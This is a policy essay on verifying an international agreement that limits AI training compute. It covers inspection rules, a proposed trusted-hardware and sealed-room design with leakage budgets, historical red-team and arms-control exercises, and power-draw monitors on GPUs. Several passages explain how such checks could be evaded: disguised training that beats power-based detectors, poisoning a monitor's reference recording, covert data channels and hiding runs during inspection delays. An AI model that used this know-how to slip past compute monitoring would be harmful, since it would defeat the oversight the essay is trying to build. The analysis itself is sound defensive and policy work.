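Some of the rules would suit a data centre badly. A chemical plant can protect its secrets by logging off its computers without hiding its tanks, but in a data centre the computers are what the inspectors came to check. The state also gets at least 12 hours' notice and can then take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them in. Those five days are long enough to stop a hidden run and erase the evidence. Inspectors may watch the exits and check departing trucks, but they may not search people, so someone could carry out a finished model on a disk in their pocket.

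Limiting inspectors to a random sample of buildings would protect secrets but greatly reduce the chance of detecting a violation. Suppose the million chips in the running example fill 100 halls of 10,000 each. If inspectors may enter ten halls, they have only a 10 per cent chance of choosing the one with the hidden run.

The restriction on chemical analysis is more promising, because it lets inspectors get a yes-or-no answer to a narrow question. For AI, they might ask whether a job logged as a weather forecast really was one. But the answer has to come from a machine that both states trust.

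### Equipment that two rivals can both rely on

The prover needs to know that a monitoring device leaks nothing, and the verifier needs to know that the readings are accurate. These aims conflict because a verifier that builds the device can hide a transmitter inside, and a prover that builds it can rig the readings.

The two states can design the inspection device together. Cankaya cites CIVET, a system for checking nuclear warheads without revealing how they work. It analyses radiation readings with jointly developed software on simple hardware, and shows inspectors only a "go" or "no-go". The difficulty is making sure the finished device matches the agreed design.

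*Random selection* helps with this. Suppose the verifier supplies 100 identical devices, and the prover picks ten at random to take apart and installs some of the others. The prover would have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one altered device if the verifier had altered 20, but only a 10 per cent chance if it had altered one. The verifier also needs to take installed devices away for testing, in case the prover has tampered with them. Cankaya suggests making the optical parts easy to swap, so that they can go to a laboratory at short notice.

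With *duplicate devices*, each state builds its own device. Both devices receive the same data, and no result is released unless their outputs match. Neither state has to trust the other's electronics, but both devices could share a flaw, and either state can block a result by making its device give a different output.

*Simple analogue parts* use no electronics. An optical splitter copies the light in one glass fibre into two, and both sides can check the splitter under a microscope. Such parts can copy or block a signal but can't analyse it.

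| Approach | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joint design | Both sides know what the device should do | The finished device may differ from the design |
| Random selection | Exposes widespread tampering | Misses rare or undetectable changes |
| Duplicate devices | Each side relies on its own | Shared flaws; deliberate disagreements |
| Analogue parts | Easy to inspect | Can't do calculations |

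Joint design and random selection both depend on recognising an altered chip, which may be impossible. Manufacturers control how silicon conducts electricity by adding tiny amounts of impurities, called dopants. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip just by changing how the dopants are distributed. The altered chip has no extra components and its layout matches the design, so the change is almost invisible under a microscope.

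Testing the chip's behaviour may not help either, because a hidden function could respond to only one 128-bit input. The inspectors would need about 10¹⁹ years to try every possible input, even if they tested a trillion a second. Even the part that turns light from a cable into data contains a complex processor in which someone could hide such a function.

### Cankaya's design, step by step

Cankaya recommends giving up on a chip that both states trust. In his design, each state relies only on processors it made itself, and only the analogue parts need both states' trust.

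1. *Copy the traffic.* Optical splitters copy all the data that passes between a group of AI servers and the outside world.
2. *Send out hashes.* A simple device that the verifier trusts calculates hashes of this traffic, and only the hashes leave the building. The prover calculates them too, to check that the device sends nothing else. It also re-sends the signal at irregular times, which removes messages hidden in the timing or the light itself. The verifier gets a copy of the re-sent signal to make sure that the prover hasn't changed the hashes.
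3. *Keep the originals.* The prover stores the traffic, or keeps the means to reproduce it, with a list of what each part supposedly contains.
4. *Challenge at random.* The verifier later picks some of the hashes and sends its choice through a one-way link. The hashes act as commitments, so the prover can no longer swap the records.
5. *Re-run the work in a sealed room.* The prover feeds in the matching traffic and everything needed to repeat the computation, including the weights. At least three separate computer systems repeat it and check whether it was allowed. The prover trusts one, the verifier another, and a third party the last.
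6. *Release a narrow answer.* If the systems agree and all is well, only the hashes they checked might leave the room. If they find a violation, the answer could identify the suspicious data by its hash. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

The computers in the sealed room need fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to trust fully. Cankaya proposes putting a small trusted processor in charge of each fast chip. The processor gives the chip the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, then compares the two answers itself. A rigged chip therefore can't just copy the claimed answer.

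### A leakage budget in bits

Large secrets are fairly easy to protect. A model with 500 billion 8-bit weights takes up 4×10¹² bits. Cankaya thinks hidden channels out of the server halls, such as radio signals, can realistically be limited to less than a few kilobits a second. At 1,000 bits a second, stealing the whole model would take about 127 years.

The sealed room needs much stricter limits because the verifier's computer handles secret data there and could be programmed to pick out something small but valuable. The computer can't send this out directly, since the prover compares every output. But it could be programmed to give a wrong result, so that the outputs don't match and no answer appears. Cankaya counts each such fault as one leaked bit and proposes an agreed limit on how often faults may happen.

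One bit per fault can be an underestimate. If the verifier's computer can choose which check to spoil, its choice carries information too. With n checks and at most k faults, the most it can leak is

log₂[C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] bits,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k checks out of n. With the 299 monthly checks from the running example and at most one fault, there are 300 possible patterns (299 with one fault and one with none), and log₂ 300 is about 8.2. The room can reduce the leak by combining each day's checks into a single answer:

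| Faults allowed in 29 days | Most that can leak with 299 separate answers | Most that can leak with 29 daily answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 bits | 4.9 bits |
| 2 | 15.5 bits | 8.8 bits |
| 3 | 22.1 bits | 12.0 bits |

Daily answers can delay an alarm by up to a day, which is probably acceptable for a 29-day run.

What a bit is worth depends on the secret. At 8.2 bits a month, leaking the whole model would take about 40 billion years and a 256-bit encryption key just over two and a half. A location needs about 23 bits to pick out one square kilometre in a country of 10 million, so it could leak in three months if it appeared in the data. The answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a military customer uses a certain model, could leak with a single fault. (Cankaya's design makes a stolen key less useful by keeping confidential data inside the building even when it is encrypted.)

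A strict budget also causes false alarms against the verifier. If untampered equipment disagreed in 0.1 per cent of checks, an honest verifier would exceed a limit of one fault a month about once every two years.

### Attacks and costs that remain unresolved

Nobody has built Cankaya's full system. It best suits inference, where a few hundred chips can work as a separate group and little data crosses the boundary. In training, far more chips exchange data, so the boundary might have to surround the whole cluster. Otherwise, the verifier would have to tap the much faster links inside the cluster, and engineers are still studying whether simple splitters can work at those speeds.

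Data could also bypass the splitters. Cankaya considers radio signals and power lines the most serious routes, and recommends jamming the signals and filtering the lines. The best existing filters are made in small batches and need a lot of manual work, so they would be hard to supply to hundreds of sites. The draft also leaves open how to install the equipment and power the sealed room securely. Putting a room in every data centre would give a spy more places to attack, but sharing a few rooms would require secret data to leave the sites.

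Cankaya's goal, rather than estimate, is for the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. At $30,000 a chip, the million chips in the running example cost $30 billion, so the equipment would have to cost less than $3 billion, and ideally less than $300 million.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room, so that the verifier's computers would never handle the prover's secrets. Cankaya's calculations use an older system that took 803 seconds to prove a computation on 2,048 tokens, or about 2.6 tokens a second. Anthropic's FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on a newer chip. Making such proofs reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips is still an open problem, and the verifier would need this to match the recorded traffic bit for bit.

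None of these measures hides where a data centre is. The declaration gives its location, and people who visit to check the splitters may see where the power and cooling enter. If a state fears air strikes more than theft, the agreement could keep inspectors away from those areas and use only inspectors from third countries. Coe and Vaynman warn that a third party helps only if both states believe it is impartial and that the rival's spies haven't infiltrated it.

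## Testing a verification system with red teams

A seal or a power meter can work as designed and still fail against someone trying to defeat it. A *red team* is a group assigned to defeat a system to find its weaknesses before anyone relies on it. Governments have tested inspection methods for arms control since the 1960s, but in several of the best-known exercises nobody was really trying to cheat. Such exercises can show that a procedure is workable, but not whether a state could evade it.

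### Designing the test

A red team may fail because the system is strong or because the team is weak. Test designers therefore have to record the attackers' budget, time, knowledge of the system and physical access to it. The state in the running example could spend hundreds of millions of dollars and rehearse for years. No red team will match that, but the designers can make up some of the difference by giving the team blueprints and spare copies of the equipment, and by letting it question the engineers.

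In *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston (2005) advises assessors to assume that the adversary already understands the security measures. Johnston thinks that hackers, tinkerers and loophole finders make good attackers. Johnston's team at the US Los Alamos laboratory included an artist and a former car body repairer, and it assessed hundreds of seals and cargo security programmes.

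A red team's access to a system can matter more than its budget. In 2025 academic researchers used cheap equipment attached to the memory to break into the protected areas of widely used server processors. They could then forge the evidence that a processor is running securely. The manufacturers had not designed those protections to stop someone with physical access, which a state prover always has. A red team that could attack only over the internet might have judged the same processors secure.

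The designers also need to define success. In the running example, the red team might win if it completes 10²⁵ undeclared operations before the verifier confirms a breach. A full-size test would take 6.94 million chip-hours, or about $14 million at $2 an hour, which two governments could afford. A referee could hold a sealed declaration of the run, so that the test itself didn't break the agreement. The inspectors shouldn't know when the attack will come, and the test should include long honest periods. Without those periods, inspectors could get a perfect score by raising an alarm every time.

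Johnston wants the findings to reach the most senior appropriate person without anyone in between editing them. Sponsors rarely pay for the last stages of an assessment, in which the team demonstrates its attacks and rigorously tests the countermeasures. These stages are expensive, and they make security managers uncomfortable by proving that the weaknesses are real. A treaty inspectorate's managers would have the same reason to prefer a vague report, so somebody outside the inspectorate should run the test and receive the results.

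### Real warheads, fake warheads and falsified measurements

The United States ran an unusually realistic test, called FT-34, in 1967. It had offered to destroy nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union did the same, and wanted to know whether inspectors could tell that the weapons were real without learning how they worked. Twenty-six inspectors visited four American nuclear plants. Nearly all were serving officers, with some experience of nuclear weapons or chemistry. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) reports that the plants presented 40 real weapons and 32 fakes.

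The inspectors worked in small teams with four levels of access. They had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for thinking it was fake.

| What inspectors could use | Fakes recognised | Real weapons called fake | Classified items revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside view, weight and size | 3% | 15% | 34 |
| Also open access doors and Geiger counters | 40% | 10% | 41 |
| Also photographs and better radiation detectors | 53% | 8% | 60 |
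| Also X-ray plates | 62% | 5% | 112 |

At the lowest level of access, about six out of seven accusations were against real weapons, so the inspectors would have made fewer errors by accusing nobody. More access reduced both false accusations and missed fakes. But even with X-rays, inspectors missed more than a third of the fakes, and the X-rays revealed over three times as many secrets as looking at the weapons from the outside. The agency concluded that inspectors would need to watch the whole destruction process to be reasonably sure.

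The percentage of fakes that inspectors recognised depended heavily on which fakes the designers chose. They built four types and expected inspectors to recognise three of them, each at a higher level of access than the last, but never the fourth. This plan predicted recognition rates of 0, 25, 50 and 75 per cent as access increased, fairly close to the actual results. A cheating state would have no reason to use the three weaker designs, so the average across all four does not show how often its best design would fool inspectors.

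The laboratory test was harder for the inspectors. After the plants had dismantled the weapons, the inspectors checked the purity and composition of the plutonium and uranium in the plants' own laboratories. Plant staff secretly altered instruments or substituted materials in 187 of 504 operations. The inspectors caught seven (about 4 per cent), mostly because equipment broke down or a technician made a mistake. A team of three professional scientists then tried and caught none.

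The staff also got better at cheating as the test went on, which supports Cankaya's worry about a state that can rehearse in private. The agency recommended that inspectors have complete control of any laboratory they rely on, which supports the case for re-running logged AI work on computers that the prover doesn't control.

### How quickly people can defeat seals

Seals have had more hostile testing than most verification equipment. Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, give results for 244 designs, 19 per cent of which play some role in nuclear safeguards. Defeating a seal means opening it and then closing or replacing it without being detected. The median attack took 43 seconds, needed $5 of tools and supplies, and typically took 12 minutes to devise. Expensive seals were hardly better, since each extra dollar spent on a seal added about a quarter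 of a second to the attack.

In another test, a student used simple methods to tamper with some packaging, and 71 specialists in tamper detection did no better than guessing when they tried to spot it.

These attackers were trying to win, but they were practised assessors working directly on the seal, whereas a state's agents might first have to get past cameras and guards. Johnston and Warner add that most of the attacks have simple, inexpensive countermeasures if inspectors know the likely attacks and have practised looking for them. For instance, an examiner with a microscope could clearly see the scratches on the Sochi urine bottles.

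An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, and an attacker can often hide or erase that evidence. A proposed alternative, the "anti-evidence" seal, stores a secret and erases it as soon as somebody opens the seal. To hide the opening, the attacker would have to restore a secret they never knew. Problems with these seals include battery life and false alarms.

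### Exercises that mainly rehearsed the procedure

In November 2014 inspectors spent a month searching 1,000 square kilometres of Jordan for signs of a nuclear test by the fictional state of Maridia. *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015) describes the exercise from a technical observer's viewpoint. The organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban sent 40 inspectors and 150 tons of equipment. The exercise cost about $20 million, half of it contributed by governments and the European Union.

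Only the control team knew the scenario. The scenario's designers had set off three chemical explosions to produce seismic signals, and they added radioactive gases to some of the samples before analysis. About 25 people played Maridia. They delayed the heavy equipment, closed off an area the inspectors wanted to enter, and blamed the evidence on an earthquake, a medical isotope factory and a spilled tracer. The inspectors started with 29 areas of interest and narrowed their search to two. At one of the two, they found gases that experts considered strong evidence of a nuclear explosion.

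After the exercise, the CTBTO's head said it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us" (CTBTO, *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*, 2014). One exercise can't support that claim. The actors playing Maridia obstructed the inspectors, but the designers had planted evidence and chosen a site that suited the 15 detection techniques they wanted to test. A real cheater would choose a site where those techniques worked badly. The exercise also didn't include a case in which the inspected state was innocent, so it couldn't measure how often inspectors would wrongly accuse a state after an ordinary earthquake.

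The rehearsal was still demanding, and it revealed problems that are useful to find before a real inspection. The inspectors missed some obvious signs and took too few samples, while cameras and radiation detectors broke down and rodents chewed through the cables almost every day.

Britain and Norway rehearsed dismantling a warhead in 2009. They swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear state and Britain supplying the inspectors, and used radioactive cobalt in a mock bomb to avoid revealing secrets. The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared object had passed through the whole process. But Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) reports "obvious weaknesses" in the technology and procedures. The host supplied the inspectors' equipment, and the two sides only pretended to check it for tampering. Some seals peeled off the painted walls.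 Afterwards, participants identified several moments when the host could have diverted material or deceived the inspectors.

None of the measures could show that the object was the declared type of bomb. If the host had presented a fake at the start, perfect seals would have proved only that the same fake came out at the end.

A later exercise, NuDiVe 2022, went wrong although the hosts were trying to cooperate. Experts from 11 countries spent five days at a German research centre, where they used a weak radioactive source to simulate dismantling a warhead. According to the German Federal Foreign Office and French Ministry of Europe and Foreign Affairs' *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, the hosts suggested moving the container of nuclear material to another room before sealing it. The inspectors present agreed without asking their leader. Nobody had checked that room for hidden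 material, only one inspector was watching the container, and one of the two cameras froze. The sealing terminal also failed, and the technicians replaced it with one that nobody had authenticated.

The inspectors concluded that they couldn't rule out a diversion, though the hosts were confident that none had happened. NuDiVe therefore provides little evidence about soundness but exposes a problem with completeness, since ordinary mistakes left a cooperative host unable to prove its innocence. The independent evaluators blamed poor preparation, partly due to the pandemic, and wanted at least two inspectors present at all times. They also noticed that the outcome surprised the hosts and disappointed the organisers. Organisers who hope for a successful demonstration may be tempted to make the next exercise easier.

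### Testing monitors on AI chips

For AI, the most relevant tests use a sensor clamped around a chip's power cables. The verifier can own the sensor, so the prover can't simply forge its readings, as it could with measurements from the chip itself. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one chip while it was idle, training a model or running inference. A statistical model learned the current patterns of the permitted work (idling and inference) and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of cheating.

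Kimpson tried five ways of disguising forbidden training. The model still flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short recording segments that contained it. When run continuously, the model also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of honest work.

One alarm in 8.8 hours sounds good until the verifier applies it to a whole country. A million chips would produce

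1,000,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 114,000 alarms an hour.

This figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single event. If false alarms occur at random, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2,900 to 633,000 an hour. The calculation also assumes that every chip and program would behave like those in the test. Recording 100 chips for about four days of honest work would provide 1,000 times as much data and show whether some programs cause more alarms than others.

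The verifier could also check whether many chips raise alarms at about the same time. At the measured rate, 10,000 honest chips would produce about one false alarm every three seconds. If training started on all of them and the monitors reacted as quickly as in the test, about 5,000 would raise an alarm in the first three seconds. The difference would be obvious unless something innocent, such as a software update, affected all the chips at the same time.

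A more serious weakness is the reference recording from which the monitor learns. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time, so an operator would notice the mistake immediately. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could learn to accept training. It could then miss hidden training later, and ordinary trials on honest work wouldn't reveal the fault because they would raise no alarm. To find it, the verifier could occasionally run a known training job on a monitored chip and see whether the alarm goes off.

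Kimpson's simulated operator couldn't touch the sensor and didn't change tactics after seeing the results. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, show how much a new tactic can matter. They used the same kind of sensor on one H200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100, and disguised training in four ways. For each disguise, they tested a detector trained only on the other three. From a five-second recording, the detectors caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. They caught the hardest, which mixes small updates to a model with ordinary inference, only 48 to 88 per cent of the time.

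An extra rule aimed at this disguise raised the figure to at least 98 per cent. But the researchers wrote the rule after studying the disguise, and a real cheater would then look for a way around it. A fair test would give the improved detector to a new red team.

The four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. In the running example, that would lengthen the 29-day run to between 40 and 94 days, giving inspectors more time to find it. The disguise that was hardest to detect also updates only a small part of a model, so it may be of limited use to a state that wants to train a new model.

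Gargiulo and Kulp also describe an earlier study by Rahman and Tajdari that used measurements from the chip itself. Across 20 kinds of evasion, its detector caught 98.2 per cent on average but only 42.6 per cent of the hardest kind to detect. The lower figure matters more against a state that can rehearse, because it could find and use the kind of evasion most likely to succeed.

### What a failed attack shows

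Suppose a red team makes 30 independent attempts to forge a month of logs, and the verifier catches all of them. If each attempt had a probability p of succeeding, the chance that all 30 would fail is (1 − p)³⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5 per cent.

The verifier can therefore be 95 per cent confident that this kind of attempt succeeds less than about 10 per cent of the time. More attempts give a tighter limit:

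| Attempts, all failed | Success rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If Kimpson's 188 detected episodes were independent, the same calculation puts the chance of missing such an episode below about 1.6 per cent. They may not have been independent, because they all came from one chip. Similarly, a verifier may learn little more from thirty attempts by one team with one idea than from a single attempt.

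The limit applies only to methods that the red team tried. Thirty failed forgeries, for example, are not evidence that a building would be hard to hide. Even for seals, which are much simpler than a data centre, Johnston counts at least 105 distinct types of attack. A new tool can also invalidate an old result, as when an AI model helped someone find the Orchard flaw that experts had missed for four years. The agreement should therefore give each test result an expiry date.

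Designers can judge how much a red team misses by planting some weaknesses without telling the team. If they plant ten and the team finds six, it probably misses a good share of the real ones too. Johnston calls an assessment that finds no vulnerabilities worthless. That is a sensible reaction when the first in a series of tests finds nothing, but it seems too strong for the last, when the designers have already fixed what earlier teams found.

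### When each side keeps its best attacks

In an agreement between two rival states, each has a reason to hide what its red team finds. If state A discovers a flaw in the shared equipment, it can report the flaw and have it repaired, which stops state B from using it. Or A can keep the flaw secret in case it ever wants to cheat. Even a state that never intends to cheat might stay silent, because disclosing the attack could reveal how its intelligence services work.

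The published exercises avoided this problem in different ways. FT-34 used real weapons and real deception, but Americans played both sides and the report was secret. Britain and Norway could publish their results because they used a made-up bomb. In Jordan, experts from the United States, Russia, China, Israel and three other countries wrote the secret scenario together. Rivals can evidently design a test jointly, at least when nobody has to reveal their best way of cheating.

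An agreement could let either state have a component replaced without giving a reason, perhaps twice a year. A could remove a flaw without explaining it, although B would have to make sure the replacement wasn't rigged. The two states could also pay teams from neutral countries to attack the equipment and report to both at once, so that neither state could hold back the results. However, a neutral team would probably have fewer resources than a large state's codebreakers.

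Two independent teams can also help to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws there are. That suggests a total of

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20.

Together the teams found 16 flaws, which leaves about four undiscovered. This estimate is likely to be too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. It becomes much less reliable if the teams belong to the rival states. Each would probably withhold its hardest and most valuable attacks, so the two lists would overlap more than the teams' full findings would, and the system would look safer than it is.

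## Deciding how much verification is enough

Two governments can use tests and calculations to estimate how often a verification system would miss a violation, but they still have to judge what miss rate to accept. American officials argued about this for much of the Cold War, and people still borrow their standards when they discuss AI.

### Adequate and effective verification

Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, American officials called a treaty *adequately* verifiable if their intelligence services would detect any militarily significant cheating in time for the United States to respond. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter from a 1985 book by the physicist Allan Krass, explains the reasoning. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, described a "double bind" in which the Soviet Union could hide only cheating that was too small to matter militarily.

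The Reagan administration considered this too lax and asked for *effective* verification. Eugene Rostow, its first arms control director, kept the requirement to detect real threats in time but also wanted treaties that produced fewer ambiguous situations. Many who shared this view thought ignoring small violations would invite larger ones. As Krass points out, a verifier that looks for small violations has to watch more closely and will raise more false alarms.

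By 1988 the administration had its own treaty to defend, and the two standards had nearly merged. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of it. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* includes a very similar definition. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* reports that Nitze admitted no system could guarantee that the Soviet Union had hidden no missiles. But a secret force large enough to matter would be costly and risky, and would become less reliable over time because nobody could test-fly the missiles.

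A third group wanted proof that the other side had hidden nothing. Its best-known slogan was "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." This is true by definition, so no inspection result can count against it. One senator who disliked the word "adequately" asked Brown how his wife would react if he told her he had been "adequately faithful". Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative. The alternative to a treaty is usually a rival that faces no limits and is harder to monitor.

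In the running example, the adequate standard requires the verifier to catch a run of 10²⁵ operations in time to act. Rostow's version might also require the verifier to notice 100 chips that the state falsely reported as idle. The third group would want proof that no chip in the country had done forbidden work.

### Three inspections or seven

The most famous argument over how many inspections are enough came in talks on banning all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect some of the suspicious sites. TIME records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, when the Americans had suggested 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in spies.

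In December 1962 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev again offered two or three inspections, apparently believing that an American negotiator had already accepted about that many. Kennedy replied, in a letter that The American Presidency Project reproduces, that the only number the negotiator had mentioned was between eight and ten. By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven, and neither side moved further.

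The difference between three and seven inspections wasn't trivial. Suppose, for illustration, that seismometers recorded 70 unexplained tremors a year and five of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, three inspections would have a 20 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have a 42 per cent chance. In practice, inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors, which would raise both figures. But no seismologist could say whether 20 per cent was too low or 42 per cent was enough. Daley describes each number as a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

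The negotiators broke the deadlock by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. As the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, this removed the need for inspections, and the two sides then agreed in only 12 days to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did much less to slow the arms race because, as the National Security Archive notes, underground tests became routine.

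### What the United States did in 1987, 1999 and 2001

In 1985 Krass counted 22 American verification proposals, 20 of which included intrusive monitoring. He wondered how keen the United States would be if the Soviet Union suddenly agreed. William Colby, a former CIA director, had already remarked that the aircraft maker Lockheed might not like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

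In 1987, once the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev became willing to accept very intrusive inspections, American officials dropped their demand for "anywhere, anytime" inspections under the INF Treaty because they didn't want to face the same inspections at home. The treaty still provided for far more inspection than any earlier treaty, so the officials had originally demanded more than they needed.

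In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which covers underground tests too. The treaty got 48 votes and needed 67. Opponents said that the United States could not reliably detect very small tests, or tests conducted in a large cavity to muffle the explosion. They also feared that American weapons would become unreliable without testing. Better seismometers could address the first objection but not the second. In 2006 the treaty's monitoring network detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield below one kiloton, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty.

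In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention banning biological weapons. Its officials argued that the inspections would not catch cheaters and would expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets. Giving inspectors more access would have made cheating easier to catch but exposed more of that work and more secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between transparency and security, so the objection could well have been sincere. But that December the United States tried to end the negotiations, which suggests that it was not looking for a better protocol.

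### What evidence would satisfy an objector

Krass argues that governments often demand verification that they expect the other side to refuse. Nixon, for example, told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles with multiple warheads. His chief negotiator thought Nixon must have known that Moscow was unlikely to accept. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, adds that such demands can rest on real technical problems, such as the fact that a muffled nuclear test is harder to detect. Opponents of a test ban emphasised how easy muffling might be, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be to do in secret.

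Those who want strict verification reply that weak agreements reward cheaters. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* disputes that Soviet violations were too small to matter, citing a new missile and the Krasnoyarsk radar. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, apply the argument to AI. They write that American courts would make American companies obey an agreement, while China's government would make sure that its own side did not comply.

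The history gives them some support. The Soviet Union built its huge biological weapons programme under a convention that had no routine inspections. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) points out that INF inspections ended in 2001 and that American officials learned of a Russian violation after 2010. (Inspectors had visited only listed sites, so they might have missed it anyway.)

However, several of these critics' examples are failures to respond, which more inspectors would not have solved. Satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar while it was still under construction. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that other countries knew Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to enforce it. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* likewise complains that the Soviet Union kept the gains from its violations because the United States did not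 react.

One way to tell whether better verification would change an objector's mind is to ask what evidence would satisfy them. Suppose a cheating state would carry out a hidden run every month, and the verifier's checks catch each run 95 per cent of the time. The table shows how likely three observers should think it is that the state is cheating, after each month in which the checks find nothing:

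| Observer | At the start | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided, and trusts the checks | 50% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Almost sure of cheating, but trusts the checks | 99% | 83% | 20% | 1% |
| Almost sure of cheating, and thinks a cheater could beat every check | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The second observer is very suspicious but changes their mind within three months. The third never does, because they would expect clean results from a cheater too. A red team might persuade the third observer, if that observer would accept its findings. John Foster Dulles, US Secretary of State in the 1950s, may have been impossible to persuade. Krass cites a study that found no relationship between what the Soviet Union did and what Dulles said about it in public.

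Evidence could address Vice President JD Vance's doubt about pausing AI development. According to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Vance said he didn't know whether the United States would pause, partly because China might not. Dodge and Hochberg are harder to satisfy. They say that computing time, model weights and engineers cannot be inspected or capped, but their main objection is that China would join an agreement only to gain an advantage, and power meter readings could not resolve that objection.

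This doesn't make them insincere, since they openly prefer to deny China advanced chips and treat verification as secondary. But their preferred policy would also require tracing chips, including those already sold, so it is odd to treat tracing as workable for export controls but hopeless for a treaty.

A tactical objector can also pass the test by naming evidence that the other side will never provide, as Nixon did. It therefore helps to ask whether the objector would accept the same inspections at home, a question that embarrassed the United States in 1987. It also helps to check whether the objector asks for less as the evidence improves, as a sincere one should. The United States reduced its demand from 20 inspections to seven between 1960 and 1963, partly because seismology had advanced.

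### Whether a hidden AI lead needs a stricter standard

In his double bind, Brown assumed that both sides had so many weapons that a few more would make little difference. Even then, the standard could be hard to defend in public. Krass discusses a proposed ban on making nuclear explosive material. Its supporters called it adequately verifiable if secret production of more than 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years could be detected. That would let 1 per cent a year go undetected, enough for about 1,000 weapons. Brown warned that a president who accepted this would end up on the front page of the *New York Times*. The hidden run in the running example takes up 1 per cent of the state's chip time, and a minister would have similar trouble explaining why missing it was acceptable.

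AI also weakens two of the arguments that reassured people about the INF Treaty. Colby told the Senate that the Soviet Union could hide several missiles, but that "It is not possible to hide an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times, 1988). A finished AI model, however, is a file that a state can copy onto every chip it owns. The second argument was that hidden missiles would become less reliable without flight tests, but a state can test a model in the building where it was trained.

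How much a hidden run matters depends on what the agreement allows. The rule in the running example lets both states train above 10²⁵ operations if they declare it. A secret run of 10²⁵ operations would give a state no obvious lead over a rival that had openly completed a larger one. Under a hard ceiling of 10²⁴, as in MIRI's proposal, the same run would be ten times larger than the largest run the other side was allowed.

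Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 1961. Ten hidden weapons matter much more when each side has 50 than when each has 5,000, so inspection should increase as arsenals shrink. Krass objects that Wiesner assumed distrust would stay constant. In practice, arsenals and demands for verification grew together, and successful disarmament might have made both sides less suspicious. For AI, this favours starting with a rule that requires only declarations, and adding a ceiling once both sides have seen the verification system work.

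If a hidden run would bring lasting dominance, deterring it would require a detection probability close to 100 per cent. Nobody knows how to achieve that while a state can hide 10,000 chips in an unlisted building, so demanding it would rule out an agreement without making anyone safer. It seems more useful to be strict about how soon a run is detected. Daley writes that a system that detects a run only after the state has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". A 70 per cent chance of discovery by day 10 may be better than a 95 per cent chance by day 60.

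Daley also sees a problem that no verification standard can solve. If a large lead would be decisive, the state that is ahead has little reason to join an agreement that warns its rival.

### How better monitoring can lead to new demands

Daley considers an agreement much like the running example, in which the United States and China must declare training runs above a certain size. Each side wants warning of what the other is doing. The argument is that familiar problems of verification feed one another:

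1. To check compliance, the verifier asks for data about chips and how the other state uses them.
2. The data also reveal other things, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable the country's computers are. Better AI analysis will reveal more, even from old records.
3. The inspected state therefore restricts what it hands over.
4. This leaves more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand a higher standard.
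5. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying.

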